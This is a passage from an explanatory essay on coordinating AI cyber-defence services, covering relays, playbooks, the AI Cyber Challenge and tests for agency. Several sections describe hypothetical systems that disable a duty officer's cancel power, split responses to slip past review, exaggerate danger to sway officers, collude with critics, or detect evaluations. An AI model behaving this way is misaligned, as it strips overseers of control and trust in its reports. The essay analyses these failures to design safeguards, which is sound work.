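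Approving a playbook in advance gives people months to ask questions, but they can't see the evidence from an attack that hasn't happened yet. At Ridgecrest, for example, the fixed rule for combining the estimates had looked reasonable on smaller earthquakes.

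## How specialized systems can respond together at machine speed

When components work separately, two of them may act on the same fault, or each may wait for another to act. Designers can prevent this with fixed rules, messages between components, playbooks, votes, auctions for tasks, or an orchestrator that plans the response. Power grids rely mainly on fixed rules, which shows that a large shield can work with very simple parts.

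### Protective relays

A protective relay measures the current in a power line and opens a circuit breaker when the current is dangerously high. A short circuit draws current through every line between the power source and the fault, so several relays detect it at once. If all of them opened their breakers, a fault in one street could black out a town.

Engineers avoid this by choosing settings that make the relay nearest the fault act first. ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook Section 8.2 Relay Coordination* gives the standard formula for a relay's delay:

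t = kβ / [(I/Iₛ)^α − 1]

Here, I is the measured current, Iₛ is the current at which the relay starts to respond, and k is a multiplier that the engineer sets. The constants α and β fix the shape of the time-current curve, which shows how the delay shrinks as the current rises. On the "normal inverse" curve (α = 0.02, β = 0.14), raising the current from twice to four times Iₛ halves the delay. On the "extremely inverse" curve (α = 2, β = 80), the same increase cuts the delay to a fifth. The formula assumes a steady current, but a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2018) extends the method to currents that change during the fault.

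Suppose relay 1 protects a line to one district, and relay 2 protects the line that supplies this district and several others. In ABB's example, a fault sends 1,200 amperes through relay 1, four times its Iₛ. With k set to 0.2, relay 1 trips after

0.2 × 0.14 / (4^0.02 − 1) ≈ 1.0 second

Relay 2 measures 1,700 amperes, because it also carries the normal load of the healthy districts. It has to wait until relay 1 has had time to finish. The extra wait is the coordination margin, which ABB calculates as

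260 ms (timing and measurement errors) + 50 ms (opening the breaker) + 30 ms (the period in which relay 2 can no longer cancel) + 20 ms (safety) = 360 ms

Relay 2 must therefore take at least 1.36 seconds. Its Iₛ is higher, so 1,700 amperes is only 2.4 times that value, and a k of about 0.172 gives the required delay. The two relays exchange no messages, but if relay 1 works, the current falls and relay 2 never trips. If relay 1 or its breaker fails, relay 2 ends the fault about a third of a second later but cuts off more customers.

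The settings also have to work for other faults. If relay 1 measured 3,000 amperes and relay 2 measured 3,500, the same settings would trip them after 0.59 and 0.74 seconds, which is too close together. GE Power Management's *Coordination Time in Feeder Relays* (2002) gives the usual margin as 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, measured at the highest current for which the two relays have to coordinate. Engineers can also add stages with short fixed delays for heavy faults. A fixed delay doesn't depend on how accurately the relay measures the current, so in ABB's example a margin of 150 milliseconds is enough.

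The time margins between relays add up along a chain, so the delays are longest nearest the power source, where fault currents are usually highest. A single message can shorten these delays. When relay 1 detects a fault on its own line, it signals relay 2 to wait. If relay 2 measures a high current and receives no signal, the fault must lie between the two relays, and relay 2 can trip after about 100 milliseconds. If the signal gets lost, relay 2 cuts power to more of the network than necessary but still stops the fault. ABB still requires the ordinary time delays as a backup.

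A relay can act without information about the rest of the grid, but engineers need a detailed understanding of the grid to set it. They have to calculate the highest and lowest fault currents at each point, and their settings may stop working when an operator takes a generator out of service. They can also lose track of the rules they have installed. According to WECC's *Generic Overcurrent Relay Model for the Western Electricity Coordinating Council* (2013), several relay functions that acted in a September 2011 outage were missing from the planners' standard model of the grid. Relays can also spread a blackout together even when each one operates as set.

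Relays can cope with one kind of novelty, an unfamiliar cause, because they respond to the current regardless of what produced it. The same settings work for lightning, a fallen tree or sabotage.

### Requests between organizations

In a denial-of-service attack, an attacker floods a network with traffic. A hospital under such an attack has to ask its Internet provider for help, because it can't adjust the provider's equipment itself. *RFC 9132* (Boucadair, Shallow and Reddy.K) specifies a protocol for these requests. The hospital tells the provider which addresses to protect and for how long, and the provider chooses the method. Before acting, the provider has to confirm the hospital's identity and check that the addresses belong to the hospital.

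The recommended lifetime of a request is one hour. The hospital can renew it, but if the hospital's system crashes, the request expires without anyone having to cancel it.

The flood may also stop the hospital from sending any request. The hospital can therefore file requests in advance that take effect only if the provider loses contact with it. As with the relays, lost contact triggers the protective action. An attacker could cut off contact on purpose, so this arrangement is best for mild measures that do little harm when they aren't needed.

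If two of the provider's customers make conflicting requests, the provider can notify them through the protocol, but Boucadair and colleagues leave it to the provider to decide between the requests.

### Playbooks

A playbook lets people take time to choose a response before an attack, so that machines can carry it out quickly when one happens. Each entry needs a trigger that a machine can check, a permitted action, a maximum scope, an expiry time and a way to reverse the action automatically.

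OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* sets out a common machine-readable format for security playbooks. The format has fields for validity dates, digital signatures and an impact score from 0 to 100, which estimates how much running the playbook could disrupt the organization using it. A search through records might score 1, and moving laptops into quarantine would score higher. A shield could let scripts run the low-scoring playbooks and require a person for the rest.

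A playbook's creator can revoke it permanently, but the standard does not specify what a system must do with a revoked copy, so a shield would need its own rule. OASIS also expects most shared playbooks to need changes before they work in another organization, so a national shield could not simply send the same file to every hospital.

Here is an invented entry for one hospital:

| Field | Content |
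|---|---|
| Name | Fast spread between computers, version 3 |
| Approval | Signed by the medical director and the head of network security |
| Validity | 1 January to 30 June 2027, unless either signatory revokes it |
| Trigger | Within ten seconds, three or more computers each try to contact over 500 new addresses, and a separate monitor finds the same unfamiliar program on all of them |
| Permitted action | Network switches cut off the affected computers from everything except the logging server |
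| Maximum scope | 40 computers at once, no device on the life-support list, and two uses in 24 hours |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after the first disconnection; the duty officer may extend this once, by 15 minutes |
| Automatic reversal | The switches restore each connection but allow only ten new addresses a minute for the next 24 hours |
| If the action fails | The system alerts the duty officer and takes no further action under this entry |
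| Review | Staff examine the evidence and the effects on patients within one day |

Infections from a worm as fast as Slammer would slightly more than double during the ten seconds of observation. A false alarm takes at most 40 computers out of use for 15 minutes, a loss of ten computer-hours, unless the officer extends the outage. The limit of two uses a day keeps an attacker from shutting the hospital down by setting off the trigger repeatedly.

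The reversal gives staff their records back after 15 minutes, but any malware that survives can still spread slowly. A worm that contacts only 400 addresses in ten seconds will also never set off the trigger.

### Votes, auctions and planners

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, offers some evidence about more flexible ways to coordinate. In the final, seven systems spent about 143 hours finding and repairing security flaws in real software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the systems' code and results in *SoK*.

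Two teams used weighted votes among several tools and language models to decide which parts of the code looked most suspicious. A vote has to wait for the slowest voter it needs, and it can only rank options that a component has already proposed. To repair flaws, the winner, Team Atlanta, instead raced eight repair agents against each other and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed its checks. Racing is faster than voting, but the quality of the result depends on how well the checks catch bad patches.

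In an auction, a component announces a task and services bid for it. One service might offer to analyse a file in four minutes, and another in ten minutes with greater accuracy. A fixed scoring rule picks the winner. No central component has to track which services are available or what each does best. This resembles the marketplace of programs that Drexler imagined in 1986. But bidding takes time, and a faulty or hijacked service can win with a bid it can't fulfil. Someone also has to describe the task before services can bid for it.

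An orchestrator that plans can break an unfamiliar problem into tasks and change its plan as results come in. But it is also complicated and a single point of failure. The Shellphish team built a platform to launch and connect 53 components, with the broadest range of techniques in the contest, and finished fifth. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the platform was over-engineered at the expense of reliability. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but stopped working partway through, and another crashed after producing more than 1,200 demonstrations of the same flaw. A system that reliably applied basic techniques would have placed in the top three. The teams differed in too many ways to blame orchestration alone, but an orchestrator that stops on the second day would be a serious weakness in a shield.

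Team Atlanta's system also shows that planners have to decide how to divide time among flaws. It gave each flaw 30 minutes so that it could handle dozens at once. Building Wireshark, a program with 4.9 million lines of code, used up most of that time, and the system missed a repair that one of its own agents could make in the laboratory. A planner could have allowed more time, but would then have had to choose which other flaws to neglect.

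| Mechanism | Speed | What it must know about the whole | Response to a new threat | Where the discretion lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed local rules | Milliseconds to seconds | Nothing during the event, though designers need a model of the whole | Works if the effects are familiar | With the designers, beforehand |
| Message protocol | About 100 ms between relays, usually longer between organizations | Whom to ask and what they may request | Can report the threat, but the receiver needs a remedy | With whoever grants the requests |
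| Playbook | Seconds | Whether the trigger and limits apply | None unless a trigger fits | With those who approve it, beforehand |
| Vote | As long as the slowest vote needed | The options and the voters | Can reject bad options but can't invent better ones | Spread among the voters, and with whoever sets the options |
| Auction | One round of bids, then the task | A description of the task | Can find a suitable service if someone describes the task | With whoever sets the tasks and scores the bids |
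| Planning orchestrator | Seconds to minutes or more | The threat and the state of every service | Can combine services in new ways | Concentrated in the orchestrator |

The less a mechanism needs a central planner, the more it depends on its designers having foreseen the threats. A relay needs no planner because engineers planned its response years earlier. An orchestrator can plan when the attack comes, but it then needs a broad view of the situation and wide discretion, which raises the question of whether it has become an agent.

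Designers can reduce this trade-off by writing rules about effects instead of causes, as they do for relays. They can also use simple rules to hold back a threat while a slower planner works out a new response, which it has no authority to release.

### A threat that matches no rule

Suppose malware spreads between hospitals through the ordinary exchange of patient records and quietly changes drug doses. It contacts no unusual addresses, so no playbook applies. A shield of bounded services would have to detect the problem, build or adapt a service to deal with it, test that service and release it.

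Noticing a new kind of attack may well be the hardest part. A classifier limited to known attacks will label a new one as whichever it most resembles, so it needs a "none of these" option. The shield also needs monitors that check for harm directly, for example by comparing the doses pumps deliver with those doctors prescribed.

The contest systems missed flaws when they tested for them in the wrong way. One flaw showed up only with a particular checking tool, and only the system from Trail of Bits handled it. Another caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran the test once threw away valid findings. The systems did find 22 planted flaws that had been missed by a standard method of bombarding programs with automatically generated inputs, but in 15 of those cases they had a recent code change to examine. AI clearly helps when it has a hint about where to look, but a new attack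 may not come with one.

AI can now greatly shorten the building step, at least for software repairs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent), up from 37 percent found and 25 percent repaired in the semifinal a year earlier. In the final, the systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and Trail of Bits (2025) reports that its system first scored less than five minutes into a task.

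In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the contest's widely quoted $152 is the cost per success of any kind, including finding a flaw or assessing a report, and not the cost per patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they repaired. That figure includes all the searching and the work that several teams duplicated, and it is still small compared with the cost of a hospital outage.

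Most of the planted flaws imitated past ones, so they tested the systems' ability to handle new flaws less than a real attack would. The systems also found 25 previously unknown flaws and repaired 12 of them.

Testing is less advanced. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler repair tools and had people check every patch that passed the automatic tests. One tool's patches were wrong in 20 of 53 cases, and the other's in 26 of 57. Some of the wrong patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. One gave images the wrong colours at the edges, which no automatic test had checked. In the hospital example, a similarly flawed patch could stop the malware but leave the dose calculations wrong.

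Among the finalists, about 84 percent of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, compared with 32 percent of Theori's and all of Shellphish's. Shellphish may have done better partly because it tested each patched program for another five minutes, though Zhang and colleagues think the mix of flaws it repaired also helped. Both repair tools used a model from February 2025, so newer models may make fewer mistakes. In AI Prospects, Drexler expects AI systems to write code together with a mathematical proof that it is correct, which a computer can check. This would make testing considerably faster, but the proof would show only that the code meets its specification, and someone would still have to specify details such as what a safe dose is.

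Human review remains feasible for many attacks. Checking the two tools' patches took two person-weeks, or about 45 minutes per case assuming 40-hour weeks, which is roughly as long as the finalists took to submit a patch.

Release can take far longer than everything before it. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes an official as saying that healthcare organizations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Writing a patch 45 minutes sooner would make no practical difference to a hospital that installs it 16 months later. A shield would do better to release new filters or settings for equipment that hospitals already have, starting with a few sites.

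Suppose it takes 45 minutes to build a new filter, 45 for a person to review it, and 30 to try it at a few hospitals. In those two hours, a worm like Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes, would grow more than ninefold. If a playbook had already slowed it tenfold by limiting new connections, it would grow by only about 25 percent. That would give a person time to approve the filter before its general release, even for an attack nobody had foreseen.

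Waiting for a review would not work against a worm as fast as Slammer. Even at a tenth of that speed, the worm would infect almost every vulnerable computer long before the review ended. For such attacks, people could approve a type of response in advance and let AI services fill in the details. A playbook might allow the services to write and install any filter that blocks no more than 1 percent of a hospital's traffic and expires after ten minutes. The services would have real discretion, but only over filters, so the shield would still have no fast response to an attack that these filters could not stop.

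## When a set of services starts to act as one agent

A playbook that lets AI services write their own filters still leaves most decisions with people. Designers who want a more flexible shield could go further and let a predictor rank every action available to the shield. That takes only a few lines of code, and it can turn components that have no goals into an agent.

### A predictor in a loop

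Suppose a script holds a list of 1,000 possible actions. It asks the predictor how secure the world will be over the next year if the shield takes each one. It carries out the action with the highest estimate, waits an hour and starts again. In symbols, it chooses the action a that maximizes

E[S | h, do(a)]

where E is the expected value, S is the security score, h is what the shield has recorded so far, and do(a) means that the shield carries out a.

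The predictor only answers questions, and the script only finds the largest number in a list. Together they form an agent, because they choose actions for their predicted effects on the world, hour after hour, in pursuit of the same score.

The script compares single actions, but the system plans much further ahead, because a good predictor's estimate for each action takes into account what the script will probably do next. Buying spare computers today will score well if the shield is likely to use them next week. The predictor doesn't need to check every possible sequence of actions, and ten rounds allow 10³⁰ of them, far too many to check.

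Here are some invented estimates for a shield that protects hospitals:

| Candidate action | Predicted share of hospitals online over the next year |
|---|---|
| Install a security update | 97.0% |
| Isolate an infected ward | 97.1% |
| Disable the duty officer's power to cancel responses | 97.4% |

The script disables the officer's power to cancel responses, because officers sometimes cancel ones that would have worked, even though nobody programmed the shield to resist its supervisors. A guardrail could block the action, but only if its definition of harm includes the loss of human control. One suitable example from Bengio and colleagues defines harm as the system having meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down.

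Designers can also make the loop less of an agent by removing some of its features, perhaps starting with the open-ended list of actions. A closed list of 20 reversible actions still allows about 10¹³ sequences of ten, but none of them can disable the officer's power unless something on the list does. The system still steers towards its goal, but within a much smaller range of outcomes. An entry such as "run this program" would make the list open-ended again.

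The goal and the results of earlier actions survive when the system's memory is removed between rounds, because the goal is written in the script and an isolated ward stays isolated. But the system can no longer learn an opponent's habits or follow a plan that depends on a record of its own moves, which is why Bengio and colleagues count the predictor's lack of memory as a protection. This protection stops working if the system can write to a log file that it reads in the next round.

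The designers could also remove feedback, so that the script chooses a whole sequence at the start and runs it without reading any sensors. The system would still choose the sequence for its effects, but it could not adjust the sequence partway through, so it would be nearly useless against an attacker who changes methods.

Without these three features, the system makes one choice from a short list, based on the current readings, and stops. This is close to a playbook that uses a forecast. The system has no lasting goal, so it is no longer an agent. But it also can't follow an unfamiliar attack through several stages, which was the reason for building the loop.

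### Drexler's case against the single agent

In his 2019 report, Drexler disputed the common assumption that any system of capable, rational AI agents should count as one agent. He considered the case for this assumption extremely weak.

According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, anything whose choices are consistent in certain ways behaves as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Drexler pointed out that very simple systems meet this standard of rationality, including one that never acts and one that acts only once, because a single choice can't be inconsistent with another. A service can therefore be perfectly rational without having any broad or lasting goal.

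Even if every service has a utility function, there is no canonical way to add them up. Suppose one service scores responses by how well they stop malware, and another by how well they keep wards running:

| Service | Isolate the ward | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping malware | 10 | 0 |
| Keeping wards running | 0 | 1 |

Isolation has the higher total, 10 to 1. But the units of utility are arbitrary, so multiplying the second service's numbers by 20 describes the same preferences, and waiting then has the higher total, 20 to 10. Drexler added that rational agents who interact may not even reach an outcome that is efficient for the group. They can all end up worse off than they would be under an available alternative.

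He also argued that designers can prevent services from adapting to one another's purposes by making them fixed functions, which can't negotiate. An outsider can also question one service and then its competitor, which is impossible with a single agent. For example, a duty officer who distrusts one assessment can ask a rival assessor for another.

These arguments show that a set of services doesn't have to be an agent, but they leave open whether a particular set is one. In the predictor loop, nobody has to add up the services' utilities, because the designer has already written a single score into the script. The services don't have to negotiate either, since the script chooses for them. The officer can question them separately only if there is a way to reach them without going through the orchestrator.

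Drexler accepted much of this. He wrote that people could combine services to reproduce the behaviour of a unitary AGI, and that problematic agent behaviour could also emerge unintentionally, which he considered a real concern. He expected harmful interactions between services to be routine, but thought researchers would know them well from experience by the time the systems became very powerful. Researchers would get less of that experience with a shield against rare catastrophes, because its full emergency response may not run until the first real emergency.

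### Testing a design for agency

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a test for agency that applies to any system, whatever it is made of. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit does count as an agent, since it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

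Testers can also find out what a system is adapting for by cutting causal links. In one example, a mouse on an icy track chooses to go left or right, and there is usually cheese on the right. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, it will start choosing left. If the testers then make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse will stop adapting to the ice. The mouse therefore cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

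Engineers could run a similar test on a shield in a simulated hospital network. Suppose isolating a ward normally stops the malware, but in the altered simulation it causes the malware to delete patient records. The engineers add this fact to the shield's input. A fixed playbook will keep isolating wards. In the predictor loop, the estimate for isolation will fall and the script will choose another action, so by this test only the loop is an agent.

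The engineers could then change how often officers refuse proposals. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which a person can override an agent's decisions, and find that the agent's best policy generally depends on how the overriding works. Such adaptation can be useful, for instance if the shield proposes milder responses because officers reject drastic ones. But if the shield starts splitting a drastic response into small steps that officers will approve, it is defeating the review. The test can show that the shield adapts to its supervisors, but someone still has to judge whether the adaptation is acceptable.

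Testing the components one at a time wouldn't show that the loop acts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common machine learning design in which a "critic" estimates the reward from each possible action and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose what to do. The predictor and the script work in almost the same way. If the critic's estimates stay fixed, the actor doesn't respond to changes in how the world works. Kenton and colleagues say that a coarser model, which treats the two components as one decision-maker, shows that the system is trying to influence the world, while a more detailed model that seems reasonable wrongly implies that it isn't.

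The proof that their method correctly identifies every agent assumes that agents respond optimally to every change. The testers must also be able to make the system aware of each change. Real services make mistakes, so a shield might fail to adapt out of incompetence and look less like an agent than it is. A more capable shield might recognize the test. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some AI models can already detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour.

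MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. The score measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice between two options, in a simple case where each is equally often the right one, the formula reduces to

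score = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where p is how often the system picks the option that serves the goal. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19. One that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that chooses at random scores zero.

This could help engineers look for goals that nobody intended. Suppose they simulate many incidents in which two responses protect patients equally well, but one also disables the officer's power to cancel. If the shield picks the disabling response half the time, its score for disabling the power is zero. If it picks that response 95 percent of the time, the score is 0.49, which would be alarming. But a shield that preserved the officer's power 95 percent of the time would also score 0.49, so the engineers have to check which response it favours.

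MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for goal-directedness towards anything it can't affect, so a firm limit on its authority also rules out goal-directed behaviour towards whatever lies beyond that limit. They also prove that if a system's choices can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. Engineers can therefore look for long-term goals in short simulations, provided they record enough about the state in between.

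The measure's main weakness is also the choice of what to record, because the score may be misleadingly low if the shield is steering towards something nobody thought to record. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean that it is absent. They tested the measure only on a grid of 40 squares, and they say it may take too much computation in large environments. In those tests, the score for the task's own goal fell as they made the goal easier to reach, because success then gave less evidence of deliberate optimization. A shield's behaviour on quiet days may therefore reveal little about what it would do in an emergency.

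Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking when a group of people counts as an agent. Their standard puzzle applies directly to a shield that uses votes. Suppose the rule is to isolate a ward if a program is malicious and isolation would stop it, and three assessors disagree:

| Assessor | Is the program malicious? | Would isolation stop it? | Isolate the ward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
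| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the assessors vote on the two questions and the shield applies its rule to the results, it will isolate the ward even though two of the three assessors oppose isolation. If they vote directly on whether to isolate the ward, the shield will wait, and its decision will contradict its recorded conclusions on the two questions. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Some conclude from it that a group that keeps its judgments consistent must sometimes hold views that most of its members reject, and that such a group can be an agent in its own right.

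For a designer, the warning sign would be a component that stores the shield's shared conclusions and makes later decisions conform to them. Many shields will need one, because a response that contradicts itself from hour to hour is unlikely to work. Its presence doesn't prove the shield is an agent, but it is a good place to look for a goal that outlasts the individual services.

### When services collude

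Services might also coordinate without an orchestrator. A service that proposes responses and a critic that checks them could settle into a pattern in which the critic never objects. Drexler called this collusion and listed conditions that make it easier or harder. The last column of the table applies them to the kind of shield that governments and companies would probably build.

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | A likely shield |
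|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Many services from a few suppliers |
| Effect of defectors | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Depends on the voting rule |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposing objectives | Often the same base model |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that all can observe | Single decisions, mostly unobserved | Continuous operation with shared logs |
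| Common knowledge | All know that these conditions hold | Many of the facts are not common knowledge | Public documents may describe the design |

Drexler thought the conditions that hinder collusion were easy to arrange, because they are good engineering practice anyway. Developers get better answers from several competing systems and a variety of critics. They can give every task to a fresh copy with no memory, and supply only the information the task requires. He concluded that adding untrustworthy components to a system built this way could make it safer.

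This works only if the critics really are different. As with the detectors, ten critics that share a base model may all miss the same deceptive plan.

Pricing programs can collude with little communication. Suppose two petrol stations each set a high or a low price every day. If both charge the high price, each earns 10. If one undercuts the other, it earns 16 and its rival earns 2. If both charge the low price, each earns 6. On any single day, a station earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does.

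That changes when the game repeats and each program can see the other's last few prices. Suppose each program charges the high price, but switches to the low price for two days whenever its rival undercuts it. Undercutting then gains 6 on the first day but loses 8 over the next two, when both stations earn 6 a day instead of 10. Neither program gains by breaking the pattern, so prices can stay high without the programs ever exchanging a message. Economists have found that in simulated markets, programs that learn by trial and error can reach high prices this way without being told to collude.

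These markets have few participants, similar objectives and repeated decisions that everyone can see, so they fit Drexler's list. But they weaken his claim about fixed functions. Once a program has learned the rule "charge the high price unless the rival has just undercut you", it will go on colluding even if its developers freeze it. It doesn't need to negotiate or learn anything further, because the recent prices are part of its input. Freezing a service therefore prevents this kind of collusion only if its inputs also exclude the other services' past actions.

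A shield's assessor and critic could start to act as one agent if developers trained them together and penalized both whenever a disagreement led to a costly investigation. Each could avoid penalties by agreeing with the other, and they would tend to label ambiguous alerts harmless. Developers could avoid this by training the two separately and scoring each against what happened in past incidents instead of against the other's answer.

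Requiring a unanimous vote lets one honest assessor stop a harmful response, but it also lets one faulty assessor block a necessary response, so designers might require unanimity only for drastic responses.

Diversity is probably the hardest of Drexler's conditions to meet, because few companies can train the most capable models. A shield could have hundreds of services with different names and instructions that all run on two or three base models. Drexler argued that even superintelligent systems would avoid collusion, because each would infer that the others were unlike itself and might expose it. Services built on the same model could correctly infer that they are alike and would not expose one another.

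The history of past decisions is easier to control. Auditors need complete logs, but the services don't, so operators can keep the records where only auditors can read them. This depends on the separation working in practice. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be separate had coordinated with one another in July. Operators should therefore test whether a shield's services can reach each other, rather than rely on a diagram that shows no connection.

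### Selecting for results

A shield can also gradually become more like an agent through the way people improve it. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat. If a heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would not adapt, so it isn't an agent by their definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. In reinforcement learning, where developers train a system by rewarding it for results, they likewise count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished system once it is frozen.

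Suppose the operators of a shield regularly release many versions of its assessment service and keep those that stopped the most attacks. One version in 1,000 happens to exaggerate the danger of waiting. Officers who read its reports approve responses sooner, so it stops more attacks and is twice as likely as the others to survive each round. If the operators replace the discarded versions with copies of the survivors, the odds that a version has this habit after n rounds are

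(1/999) × 2ⁿ

About half the versions exaggerate after ten rounds, and nearly all do after twenty. The shield has acquired an effective way of getting past human review without any version planning it or any developer asking for it.

Consequence-invariant training forbids this kind of selection. The ban matters because the safety bound that Bengio and colleagues proved depends on training not greatly increasing the share of dangerous predictors. In this example, ten rounds of what looks like ordinary quality control increased the share of a harmful habit about five-hundredfold.

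Choosing versions by their predicted results would have the same problem, and Bengio and colleagues rule that out too. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar proposal for systems that recommend online content. To remove the incentive to change users' opinions, designers would reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. But if developers built that model from past clicks, the system's behaviour would still depend on how people react to its recommendations. Similarly, a shield tuned on simulated officers could learn what sways real officers.

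Developers can still learn from past attacks by comparing versions on fixed tests, as the rule allows. In a test made of recorded incidents with known outcomes, exaggerating doesn't improve an assessor's score, because no officer reads its answers and the exaggeration counts as an error. But such tests can't show whether officers understand the reports well enough to act on them in time. Someone would have to study that separately, without using the results to choose between versions of the predictor.

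The rule is much harder to enforce in a market. Hospitals will buy from the supplier whose shield has stopped the most attacks, and suppliers with poor records will go out of business. Even if every supplier followed the training rule, the surviving products would still be the ones that influence the world most effectively, whatever produced that influence. Drexler concedes that evolutionary pressures can produce powerful agents from simpler systems, and his warning applies here. Buyers could reduce the pressure by comparing products on fixed tests, but they would have to ignore each product's record against real attacks, which is probably the most persuasive evidence they have.

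## Why safe components can make an unsafe defensive system

A shield can do harm even if no goal emerges from its parts. A component's specification describes what it does when its surroundings, including the shield's other components, behave as the designers expected. If the surroundings behave differently, every component can meet its specification while the shield as a whole does damage. This differs from common-cause failure, in which components fail together because they share a flaw.

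### Two defenders that obey their limits

Suppose a hospital group divides its network into 20 equal segments. An isolation service cuts off any segment whose traffic rises more than 20 percent above normal. To limit the effect of mistakes, its developers let it cut off at most one segment per minute. A rerouting service from another supplier spreads the traffic of isolated segments evenly over the rest, so that staff can keep working.

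If k segments are missing and the total traffic stays the same, each remaining segment carries

20 / (20 − k)

times its normal load.

Now malware infects four segments and makes them unusually busy. The isolation service correctly cuts off one a minute. When three have been cut off, the healthy segments carry 18 percent more than normal, which is still under the threshold. When the fourth is cut off, they carry 25 percent more, and all 16 look abnormal.

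| Minute | Segments cut off | Load on each healthy segment | Segments that look abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 118% of normal | 1, infected |
| 4 | 4 | 125% | 16, all healthy |
| 10 | 10 | 200% | 10, all healthy |
| 19 | 19 | 2,000% | 1, healthy |
| 20 | 20 | No segments left | None |

After 20 minutes the hospitals have no network, although the malware reached only a fifth of it. The isolation service never cut off more than 5 percent of the network a minute, and the rerouting service spread every load evenly. Neither separate tests of the two services nor a joint test with three infected segments would have found a problem.

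The limit of 5 percent a minute gives a duty officer 16 minutes to notice that something is wrong, but it restricts only the speed of the damage. The fix is to limit the total number of disconnected segments, with a component that counts them and blocks any isolation that would exceed the limit. If the limit is three, the hospitals never lose a healthy segment, but the fourth infected one stays connected until a person decides what to do. If the limit is five, the isolation service disconnects all four infected segments and one healthy one, then stops.

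This counter has to monitor the whole network, which neither service does, but it only needs the power to refuse requests, not to isolate segments, move traffic or propose plans. If permissions are signed, designers could make every network switch require the counter's signature as well as the authorizer's. The counter should add each permission to its total as soon as it signs it, because otherwise several requests that arrive at once could each be approved and together exceed the limit. It also has to cover every component that can take a segment offline, such as a repair service that restarts computers.

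Engineers could instead have the rerouting service report how much extra traffic to expect on each segment. That would fix this particular loop better, since the isolation service could keep finding infected segments. But somebody would have to discover the loop first, whereas the counter would limit the damage even if the cause were a faulty traffic sensor or something nobody had thought of.

A limit on the total also has drawbacks. If the limit is five segments, an attacker who infects six keeps one of them, and an attacker who hijacks the counter can block every isolation. Each refused isolation should therefore alert a duty officer authorized to raise the limit.

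### Why safety does not add up

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who ran the experiment with Knight on independently written programs, treats safety as a problem of control. She argues that an accident happens when nothing enforces a necessary limit on how a system's parts interact, which can occur even when every part works. Each controller, human or machine, acts on a model of the thing it controls. In the isolation service's model, heavy traffic meant an attack, which was true until the rerouting service began to produce heavy traffic too.

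In Leveson's method, an engineer takes each control action and asks when it would be dangerous to perform it, omit it, perform it too early or too late, or stop it at the wrong moment. Asking when it would be dangerous to cut off a busy segment might well lead the engineer to think of rerouted traffic before anyone had written software. But the method depends on the engineer knowing that the rerouting service exists and thinking of the right question.

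Computer scientists have found the same problem in security. In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two components that each protect a secret perfectly on their own can leak it when connected. In a simplified version of his argument, services A and B exchange dummy messages at random to disguise their real activity, and A also receives secret reports from outside. At a common signal, each service publishes whether it has handled an odd or even number of messages.

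A's answer alone reveals nothing, because the dummy messages make "odd" and "even" equally likely whether or not a secret report arrived. B's answer alone also reveals nothing. But both services count the same dummy messages, so if one publishes "odd" and the other "even", A must have received at least one secret report. Rival countries that let a shield inspect redacted records would face the same risk, because an analyst may learn something by comparing two records that are harmless separately. McCullough also defined a stricter security property that still holds after designers connect the components.

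For safety, engineers can write assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. The two network services might have these:

- Isolation: if no healthy segment carries more than 120 percent of its normal load, the service cuts off only infected segments.
- Rerouting: if at most three segments are missing, no healthy segment carries more than 120 percent of its normal load.

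Each service's guarantee helps secure the other's assumption, so the reasoning is circular. Circular promises can be worthless. For example, two people who each promise to tell the truth if the other does can both lie without breaking their word.

This circular reasoning is valid if both assumptions hold at the start and each service keeps its guarantee for the next minute whenever its assumption has held up to now. Neither service can then be the first to break its guarantee, so the shield will never cut off a healthy segment as long as the malware infects at most three segments. If it infects four, the rerouting service's assumption fails and the contracts no longer guarantee anything. The counter avoids this weakness because its guarantee depends only on its own arithmetic and on switches that reject unsigned orders.

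### The Iberian blackout

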